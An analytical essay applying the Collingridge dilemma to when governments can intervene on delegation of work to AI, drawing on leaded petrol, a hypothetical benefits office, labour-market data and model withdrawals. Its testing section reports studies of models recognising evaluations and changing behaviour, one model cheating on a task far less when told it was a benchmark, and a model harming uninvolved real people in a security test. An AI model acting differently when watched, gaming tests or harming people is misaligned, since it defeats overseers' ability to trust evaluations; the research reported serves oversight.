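# The Collingridge Dilemma and the Timing of Interventions on Delegation to AI

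## The dilemma of control and what it means to delegate to AI

The Collingridge dilemma is an argument about when a society can control a technology. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, called it the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments and firms could still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The early difficulty is the information problem, which is that nobody can know a technology's effects well until many people use it. The later difficulty is entrenchment, in which people, firms and other technologies adjust to a technology until changing it takes a great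 deal of time and money.

Writers on AI now often cite the dilemma. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, applies it to the question of when to act. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) holds that AI makes the dilemma worse, because firms and agencies keep putting systems into high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a harm only after it has become serious. The paper also points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. This is easy to miss because, as Genus and Stirling complain, the literature on responsible innovation cites the dilemma far more than it engages with the rest of Collingridge's work.

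### Lead in petrol and the motor car

Collingridge based his argument on cases. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson traces the dilemma to experience with nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, and to the longer history of the automobile. Collingridge also wrote about lead in the environment, and lead in petrol shows the dilemma over an unusually long period.

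In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, General Motors' chief chemist, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol cured engine knock, the premature ignition of the fuel. Needleman and Gee recount what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had thought very seriously about it but had no experimental data. Within a few years about a dozen workers had died at the plants making the additive, and New York State had banned the sale of leaded petrol. At a hearing in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government recognized the danger. The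 industry went ahead anyway. At the peak in the mid-1970s leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. It was phased out 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning. Children's blood lead then fell quickly, but soils and sediments still contain the metal.

Control was certainly slow. The information problem fits this case less well, because experts warned of the harm before the fuel had spread. They lacked strong enough evidence to overrule companies with money at stake, and for several decades hardly anyone outside the industry looked for it. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem" in Collingridge's work, named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to fix a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. So there can be "not enough known to warrant control" even when competent people have already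 warned publicly of the danger.

The motor car is a better example of real ignorance. On 20 July 1908, British members of parliament questioned John Burns, the minister responsible for local government, about cars. Hansard (1908) records that they worried about speed, dust and damage to road surfaces. One member wanted to bar from the highway any car capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on the level. Burns declined because a Royal Commission had already considered mechanical limits on speed and advised against them. Nobody in the exchange mentioned exhaust fumes, so anyone designing an intervention that summer would have aimed it at dust. Another member, who wanted the roads tarred, already thought it "impossible to do away with motor cars entirely". Over the following decades, according to Parson, societies put millions of dirty cars on the road and only then began to clean them up.

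### Degrees of delegation

With AI, what spreads through an economy is largely a practice: people hand over work. Delegation to AI means letting an AI system carry out a task or take a decision that a person or institution used to, with less than case-by-case human review. Take an imaginary public office that decides claims for housing benefit. It could bring in an AI system to any of four degrees:

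- Advice: the system reads each claim and suggests an outcome, and an official studies the file and decides.
- Action with approval: the system drafts the decision, and the letter goes out only once an official has signed it.
- Action with later review: the system decides and sends the letter, and officials afterwards check a sample, or the cases in which a claimant appeals.
- Action without review: the system decides, and nobody at the office looks at individual decisions again.

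On paper, delegation in the strict sense begins with later review, since under advice and approval a person still sees every case. In practice, an office can cross that line without anyone deciding to. An official who settles twenty claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about twenty-two minutes for each. If the office comes to expect 150 signatures a day, that falls to three minutes. The rule still requires approval, but the system now decides most claims. This matters for dating the "early" stage of delegation, because an office may be one degree further along in practice than its organisation chart shows.

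An intervention is a deliberate act by a government, firm or profession to limit, redirect, slow or undo delegation. For example, a ministry might order the office to have an official examine every refusal, or cap the share of claims the system may settle alone, or shut the system down.

### Why many small delegations make timing matter

Delegation to AI may pose a much larger danger than a bad system in one benefits office. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states, in effect irreversibly, without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. On their account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour and thought to run. A state that lives on taxes from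 its citizens' work, for example, has a reason to keep those citizens content. As AI systems take over the work, that reason weakens. Open steering also loses force, because a strike achieves little once the employer can do without the strikers. Losses in one domain add to losses in another, for instance when firms that profit from replacing people spend the proceeds on influencing policy.

According to this thesis, the harm comes from the combined effect of delegations that each look sensible. Suppose the benefits office stops approving decisions in advance and reviews them afterward instead, and an audit finds that claimants get their money sooner and that errors have fallen. The audit is right, and a thousand other offices could run equally honest audits with the same result. None of these audits would measure whether the state as a whole still depends on its citizens, because no one can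 determine that from a single office's files. Someone who waits for evidence that a particular delegation is harmful may therefore still be waiting when most of the delegating is done. Henderson had a similar worry about lead, although lead left a trace in each child's blood.

The thesis is a forecast and has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside the slow loss of human influence. If progress stalled, the pressure to delegate more would presumably ease, although existing delegations would remain in place. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The possibility that the thesis is true is enough to matter for the timing of interventions, because it describes a case in which checking each step on its own merits would not catch the harm.

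### The argument in three premises

Collingridge's sentence runs together claims that are easier to test apart. As applied to delegation, the argument goes:

1. Early on, people know too little about the effects of delegation to justify an intervention or to aim it well.
2. Later, when they know enough, changing course is slow and costly.
3. No time lies in between at which people know enough and can still afford the change.

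The conclusion that there is no good time to intervene depends on a third premise, which is mostly left unspoken. Let K be the earliest date at which the evidence justifies an intervention and shows what form it should take, and let C be the last date at which the intervention is still practical. Under the first premise, K comes well after the start, and under the second, C does arrive. Both can be true while K comes before C, and then any time between the two dates is a good time to act. The dilemma is the third premise, that K comes after C. Suppose the benefits office has solid evidence of wrongful refusals by month 18. If it still employs enough trained assessors to take the work back until month 30, it has a year in which to do so. If the assessors leave by month 12, it has no such period.

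Both dates depend on the measure being considered and the harm it addresses, as well as on the technology. A mild, undemanding measure needs less evidence, which makes K earlier, and a grave harm justifies greater sacrifices, which makes C later. The office could be too late to scrap its system but still have time to put officials back on every refusal. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and this vagueness makes the third premise look safer than it is. The premise is false as a universal law. Parson points to the record of industrial democracies since the 1970s in cutting pollution and limiting the health and safety risks of new technologies, and concludes that this history refutes the most extreme reading, but that the tension between knowledge and control is still quite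 real. Whether K falls after C for delegation to AI therefore depends on AI and on the organisations that use it.

The premises rest on two further assumptions. The first is that early change is easy. Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most choice the very first time they introduce a technique. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses this passage to explain its focus on early hearings in the US Congress. The history of leaded petrol counts against this view. In 1925 the fuel had barely reached the market, workers had died and one state had banned it, but General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil already backed it together and got their way. With AI, what counts as "early" can also differ between the buyer and the supplier. A benefits office in its first month with a system may have bought it from a supplier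 that already serves hundreds of other offices and has little reason to alter the product for one more.

The other assumption, that use reveals effects, has much in its favour. Van de Poel, in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, holds that the large uncertainties around a new technology often shrink only after its introduction into society, and proposes treating that introduction as a social experiment. But people learn from an experiment only if somebody records the results and has something to compare them with. The public learned rather little from decades of leaded petrol, because almost all the research came from the industry and its sponsored scientists, who described the lead in people's bodies as normal. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that the levels were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. The benefits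 office could lose its basis for comparison in a similar way. A wrongful refusal comes to light if the claimant appeals, or if an experienced assessor looks at the file and disagrees, but an office that has dismissed its assessors has only the appeals.

If a premise fails, the position is better than Collingridge feared, because there is some good moment to act. If one of these assumptions fails, the position is worse. Control is difficult from the start if early change is in fact hard, and if use reveals nothing, change becomes harder over time without anyone learning more about the technology's effects.

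### The pacing problem and the precautionary principle

Discussions of AI policy often mention the dilemma together with the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. For example, *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* explains that European rules on genetic engineering divide products into those for contained use and those for deliberate release. That division made sense for the few applications that existed when legislators drew it, but it now fits badly with products such as a biosensor for detecting arsenic. Faster lawmaking would help there, but it would not remove Collingridge's difficulty. Even a parliament that could pass a statute overnight would not know what to forbid in the benefits office's first month, and if it passed one in the tenth year,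 the office would still have to recruit and train assessors it no longer has. Legislators can also be slow to address a harm that everybody understands, in which case pace is the only problem.

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting in the situation that the dilemma describes. Under the mild form that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures. Stronger forms put the burden of proof on whoever introduces the technology. Henderson took this stronger position when he insisted that nobody should bring tetraethyl lead into general use before there was absolute proof that it posed no danger to the public. In the benefits office, the same position would limit the system to giving advice until someone had shown that no claimant would ever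 be worse off because of it, a standard that the human officials would not meet either.

Someone can accept the dilemma and still reject precaution because they think the benefits of going ahead outweigh a costly repair later. Precaution also addresses only part of the information problem, since it can justify acting before the evidence is in but does not show which harms to target. A parliament that took precautions in 1908 might have spent its effort on the dust raised by cars. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions whose errors people can find soon and correct cheaply.

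## What can be known before delegation is widespread

The dilemma's first premise is that people know too little early on to intervene well. Whether this is true of AI depends on the effect in question. Single-system effects come from the behaviour of one AI system. The software in the benefits office might refuse valid claims or leak a claimant's medical records, and a tester can check for both before it decides any real claim. Aggregate effects appear only when many organisations delegate. Trainee assessors can apply elsewhere if one office stops hiring them, but if every office stops, nobody can enter the occupation, the remaining assessors have less bargaining power, and a government that used to need thousands of cooperative officials to pay out benefits can manage without them. Neither testing the software nor auditing a single office would reveal these effects.

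*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar distinction by cause, separating misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, from systemic risks such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. Competition, for example, can push a firm to release a badly tested system. But the distinction matters for premise one because there is now a large effort to test for misalignment and hardly anything comparable for systemic risks.

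### Testing a system before release

Suppose the benefits office runs 5,000 old claims through the software and finds no serious error. A rule of thumb is that if n independent cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.06%, or 1,200 serious errors a year in a country that decides two million claims annually. The test is therefore useful for ruling out a system that is often wrong, but it can miss rare failures, which would then appear only in real use. The estimate also depends on future claims resembling the old ones, and claimants may fill in the form differently once they know that software reads it.

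Tests work best for measuring what a system can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. No comparable testing existed for car exhaust in 1908.

It is harder to predict what a capable system will choose to do. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a risk report that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report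 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own document. Still, if limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason weakens with each more capable model.

An earlier review shows that some evidence arrives only after release. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the supporting evidence inadequate. For example, a survey of how staff used the model was too small and poorly framed, and the report had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because more evidence had come in since the release, including METR's own evaluations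 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic turned out to be right about the risk, but it released the model before it had a sound case for that conclusion.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this testing relies on models behaving in use as they do under test, but current models often recognise tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as people intend).

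That number doesn't measure changes in behaviour, since a model can consider whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic has published a figure more closely tied to behaviour, which the pseudonymous cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to study transcripts of Anthropic's own behavioural audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might become more careful than usual, or it might guess wrongly what the testers want and do worse.

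*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, examines how six models respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often misjudged the purpose of a test also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

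A small experiment on another model suggested the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions opened with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result need not conflict with the OpenAI study, which used different tasks. But together the two studies mean that nobody can correct a test score by a standard amount, because even the direction of the error may depend on the model and the task.

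Asking a model about its intentions does not get around the problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against uninvolved real people during a security test at AISI. The model often did the same in the replays, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. I expect most regulators would find that sensible, but given the OpenAI results, a failed test also needs a second look in case the model misread the test's purpose.

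### Who holds the knowledge

Premise one does not specify who knows too little. With leaded petrol, experts knew enough to give a warning, but the people deciding did not act on it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) argues that something similar happens inside software companies, and objects that Collingridge identified a problem of timing without explaining why the knowledge is missing. On Gogoll's account, an organisation often has the relevant knowledge, but the person making the decision does not. A developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, and think of this as a technical trade-off with no bearing on privacy. If the developer does raise a concern, colleagues may discount it because ethics is not the developer's field. Gogoll concludes that no single remedy, such as ethics training or a review board, can close the gap. His argument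 is theoretical, and a well-run review board might do better than he allows. But if he is even partly right, some of the information problem lies in getting existing knowledge to the people who make decisions, which can be done before delegation is widespread.

The gap in knowledge between a developer and the public is wider. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. One was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, which also means test results go out of date sooner.

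METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and openly describes the limits of voluntary access. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. A government that relies on such reports learns a lot more than it would without them, but only what the companies agree to release.

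Monitoring systems in use may also become less informative. A common method is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, and to intervene before harm occurs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If this continues, widespread use will reveal less about individual systems than Collingridge's argument assumes.

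### The missing white-collar jobs

Employment is the aggregate effect with the best data, but the cause of its recent changes is disputed. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people employers never hired, and the report listed AI as a possible cause.

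It could hardly have concluded more with that method. A gap of this kind is the difference between a count and a projection, so its size depends on the growth rate assumed. An imaginary economy with 40 million office jobs in 2019 would have 44.4 million by 2026 if they grew by 1.5% a year, but 42.9 million if they grew by 1%. If growth was going to slow to 1% anyway, projecting 1.5% would produce a gap of 1.5 million jobs without any effect from AI. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on a projection and is harder to explain away. But it began about five months after the release of ChatGPT and about a year after the US central bank started raising interest rates, when many technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. There is also no record of the jobs that employers never advertised, whereas a layoff has a date, an employer and often a stated reason.

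Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing workers who are more and less exposed to it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the first version of the paper, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. They compared occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm equally, such as higher interest rates. This does not rule out a shock that falls mainly on young office workers, although the result held when they excluded technology firms.

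*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of them. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, found that the mix of occupations in the American economy was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread, and that part of the shift had started before ChatGPT.

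These findings are compatible. Young people could be doing worse in a few occupations without much change in national totals, and Danish workers who already had jobs could be fine while American graduates struggled to find work. The two studies that found little effect also cover a period when AI at work mostly meant chatbots, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

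### Why more use may not settle the cause

More data will help with some of this, but one obstacle gets worse as delegation spreads. Suppose that the percentage change in a firm's junior posts is

T + a·x + b·X

where x is 1 if the firm itself has delegated to AI and 0 if it has not, X is the share of all firms that have, and T stands for everything else. Comparing the two groups of firms at the same date removes T, but it removes b·X as well, since both groups live in the same economy. Let a be −2, let b be −8, and let half of all firms have delegated. The delegating firms then lose 6% of their junior posts to AI and the others lose 4%, an average of 5%. The comparison shows a difference of 2 points. A researcher who applied that difference to the half of firms that delegated would put the average loss at 1%, and would miss four-fifths of it.

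The effect b can also be positive, if cheaper services create work elsewhere, in which case the comparison exaggerates the loss. Whether positive or negative, b is the part that matters for aggregate effects. For example, an employer who has bought no AI can still gain bargaining power by telling staff that software could do their jobs, so even firms that have not delegated are no longer an untouched comparison group. To measure b, researchers need places or periods in which X differs. Comparisons with earlier years are confounded by changes in interest rates and everything else in T. Comparisons with other countries are difficult because the countries differ in many other ways and their firms increasingly use the same few models.

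Slow changes also take longer to detect. If junior hiring falls by one percentage point a year, and random variation around that trend has a standard deviation of three points, it takes about eight years of annual figures before the estimated decline is twice its standard error. Monthly payroll records can shorten the wait, but detecting a decline does not identify its cause. The decline may have more than one cause. High interest rates might lead a firm to stop hiring, and AI might then let it manage without new staff when rates come down. If either cause were removed, the jobs would return, so there is no unique answer to what share of them AI destroyed.

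An institution's dependence on people's cooperation shows when they withdraw it, for example by going on strike. Until they do, a government that could run its benefits system without officials looks much like one that could not, even after decades of smooth operation.

### Early indicators

Kulveit and colleagues, who put forward the gradual disempowerment thesis, propose tracking human influence directly. For the economy, they suggest measuring the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content that AI produces. For the state, they suggest examining AI's role in policymaking, the courts and the security services, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.

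Labour's share of income is the easiest of these measures to obtain, but like the jobs figures, it changes for many reasons, so changes are hard to attribute to AI. The share of decisions that AI makes is closer to what people worry about and should change earlier. But organisations would have to report it, and the benefits office, whose officials sign 150 decisions a day, would probably report that humans make all of them. Time spent per decision would be a better measure, as would the number of claims staff can settle in a drill where the office switches the system off for a week. Youth employment in exposed occupations is already available monthly, though it measures work, and influence only indirectly.

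Any indicator also needs a level at which somebody has agreed to act, and people can disagree about whether that level has been reached. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. They published this on 5 November, nearly four months later. A threshold for a whole economy would be harder to agree on and measure, since in this case a single company chose its own threshold and the evaluators had seen its internal data.

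### Where the first premise holds

The Collingridge dilemma's first premise, that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used, is mostly false for what an AI system can do, since testers can measure much of that before release. It is partly true for how a system will behave. Tests catch common failures but miss rare ones, and a model that recognises a test can appear safer or less safe than it is. Wide use reveals more about behaviour, provided that someone can still monitor the system and the developer shares what it finds.

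The Collingridge dilemma assumes that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used and become clear afterward. For the aggregate effects of delegation, the first assumption holds, but the second largely fails. K, the earliest date at which the evidence justifies an intervention, may therefore come late, or never if the standard is proof that delegation caused the harm. Meanwhile, C, the last practical date for acting, still approaches.

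## How delegation becomes hard to undo

The dilemma's second premise is that changing course later is slow and costly. Genus and Stirling list the obstacles Collingridge blamed: entrenchment, competition (which makes it expensive for a firm to hold back while its rivals go ahead), the dogmatism of experts, and the drawbacks of large scale. He also described a forecasting trap he called the hedging circle. Some of these apply to AI much better than others.

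### Entrenchment and the people who gain from it

Once software decides claims in the benefits office, the office may redesign its form to make it easier for the software to read. The tax authority may connect its database to the decisions, and the finance ministry may cut the salary budget. Each adjustment makes sense, but each is one more thing that must change if the office withdraws the system. Two years later, the director could still cancel the contract in an afternoon, but officials would have forms that are slow to process by hand, and the tax authority would be missing data.

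Adjustment also creates supporters. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct later control. With leaded petrol, these were mostly companies. In the benefits office, they would include the supplier and the ministry, but also claimants who now get their money in two days instead of six weeks. An order to put officials back on every claim would make most claimants wait longer again to protect the minority whom the system wrongly refuses. Opposition to an intervention can therefore be broad and sincere even when the intervention is justified.

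### Scale, lead time and expert opinion

Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects can be cheap to run per unit of output, but if building them was a mistake, society has already spent most of the money and may wait years for an alternative.

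A benefits office that rents AI software can start within weeks, pay by the claim and leave when the contract ends. It shows none of the four signs, but the data centres that run the software show all four. If the office cancels its contract, the industry does not shrink, because the owner of the data centre still has the capacity and a strong reason to sell it to somebody else.

The dogmatism of experts is harder to judge in the case of AI. Collingridge thought that experts attached to an established technology tend to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, partly because large organisations and governments commission their work. Unequal funding and secrecy rules then protect their views from criticism. Secrecy is a problem with AI, since developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. But AI researchers argue publicly about whether their field is dangerous, whereas one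 authority dominated lead research in the 1930s.

Dogmatism seems more likely inside the organisations that delegate. If the ministry wants to know whether the benefits office's system works, it will probably ask the manager who recommended buying it. That manager knows the system best and has the most to lose if it doesn't work.

### The hedging circle and data centres

Collingridge illustrated the hedging circle with electricity planning. Planners made generous forecasts of demand as a precaution and ordered large power stations to match. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, so demand grew roughly as forecast. As Genus and Stirling explain, the planners saw error as failing to meet forecast demand, which made building more central power stations look safer than energy efficiency or smaller, local sources.

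Data-centre building could follow the same course. Suppose several competing builders expect to sell 100 units of computing a year at $1 each. Of that dollar, 30 cents pays for electricity and other running costs, and 70 cents repays the cost of the buildings and chips. But at $1, customers want only 60 units. The builders have already paid for the buildings and chips, so selling at any price above 30 cents is better than leaving machines idle, and they undercut one another. If demand is inversely proportional to price, the price settles at 60 cents and customers buy all 100 units.

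So far this is an ordinary glut. Investors lose 40 cents on every unit, and if they stopped building, the price would eventually return to $1 and demand to 60 units. But demand doesn't fall that far if customers have reorganised around the low price. At 60 cents, the benefits office finds it worthwhile to have the software decide claims, and it dismisses its assessors. When the price returns to $1, the office pays it because it no longer has anyone to do the work. If enough customers are in that position, demand at $1 might now be 90 units. The original forecast was wrong about what people wanted, but demand would now be close to it because investors built to meet it.

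The next forecast then starts from 100 units in use. Safety margins can also multiply. If data-centre companies request 20% more power than they expect to need, and the electricity company plans for 20% more than its customers request, the system ends up with 44% more capacity than customers expect to need (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

There are two reasons to doubt that the circle is as strong for AI as it was for electricity. First, chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, whereas a power station can run for decades, so investors have to decide again fairly often whether to keep losing money. The buildings and grid connections last longer, but they are a smaller part of the cost. Second, if AI is as useful as the builders believe, customers would have wanted 100 units at $1 anyway. Full data centres are consistent with either explanation, and so are falling prices, since better chips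 and software would lower prices even without a glut.

The circle does make intervention more expensive in one clear way. A limit on delegation that would have cost the builders little before construction would now leave them with capacity they cannot sell. With 70 cents a unit at stake, they would have reason to fight it.

### Turning a model off

A supplier can turn software off far faster than a country can replace its power stations. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The government feared that attackers could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was removing access for every customer in order to comply, although it objected to the recall of a model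 it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Access returned at the end of June, after the company and the government worked together on the security concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the market had effectively returned to its state before the order. The episode is strong evidence that a government can stop the use of a widely deployed model within hours. It is much weaker evidence about dependence on AI in general, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout. Customers could switch to another system and did not have to do the work themselves.

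Users can make withdrawal harder even when a close substitute exists. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model for 451 days. Thousands of people protested within hours, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) collected comments in which Japanese users expressed similar attachment.

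Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under "#keep4o" are those who mind the withdrawal most, so the percentages don't measure how common dependence was among ordinary users. But a company trying to withdraw a product has to deal with the people who complain, even if they are few.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after reversing an earlier decision to retire it. It gave users about two weeks' notice, and this time the decision held (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version is not necessarily an effective replacement for people who have built habits around the old one. That seems right, and it is a reason to give users notice, but those habits did not stop OpenAI from retiring the model.

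### An ordered phase-out at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense is a harder case because it had built Anthropic's AI model, Claude, into its own systems before deciding to remove it. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses of Claude in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and declared the company a risk to its supply chain. *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reported on 27 February that the phase-out would take six months.

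Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, who said that swapping one model for another was simple. It took longer to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it, get security approval for its replacement and retrain staff. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong. She worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

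*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of technology, put the move off Anthropic at about 90% complete. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, had switched months earlier. Anthropic fought the blacklisting in court, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld it in September.

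The department missed its deadline. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put the delay at more than a month. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a South Korean news report that drew on the BBC, put it at about two months and attributed it to Claude's presence in several systems. The BBC reported the end of use on 5 October, just over seven months after the order.

Seven months is a long time to replace software, but very fast for a change of infrastructure. It is hard to say whether other organisations would be faster or slower. Military security rules slowed the department down, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months. But she also described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot's than an independent agent's, with no connection to weapons. A model that made decisions without review would probably have been harder to remove. Michael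 called the transition "great", but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the outcome as a success.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Falling prices make that mistake easier to avoid. Suppose the benefits office pays $2 to have software decide a claim and $20 to have an official do it. Running a second supplier's software alongside the first adds $2 a claim, or only 20 cents if the price of AI falls by 90%. The office can then keep a tested replacement ready, but going back to officials still costs $20 a claim.

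The Pentagon kept delegating work to AI after it replaced a supplier with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. A phase-out like this removes harm that comes from one company's model, but it doesn't reduce harm that comes from an institution's dependence on AI.

### Going back to unaided work

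Very few cases show what happens when people lose access to AI. The best known is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which the national data protection authority imposed over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted late that month. Two groups of economists used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing Italian programmers' public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub with that of programmers in nearby countries.

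*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the four after it, for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, apart from small declines in routine work such as fixing bugs. For the first two working days of the ban, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and the quality of their work rose.

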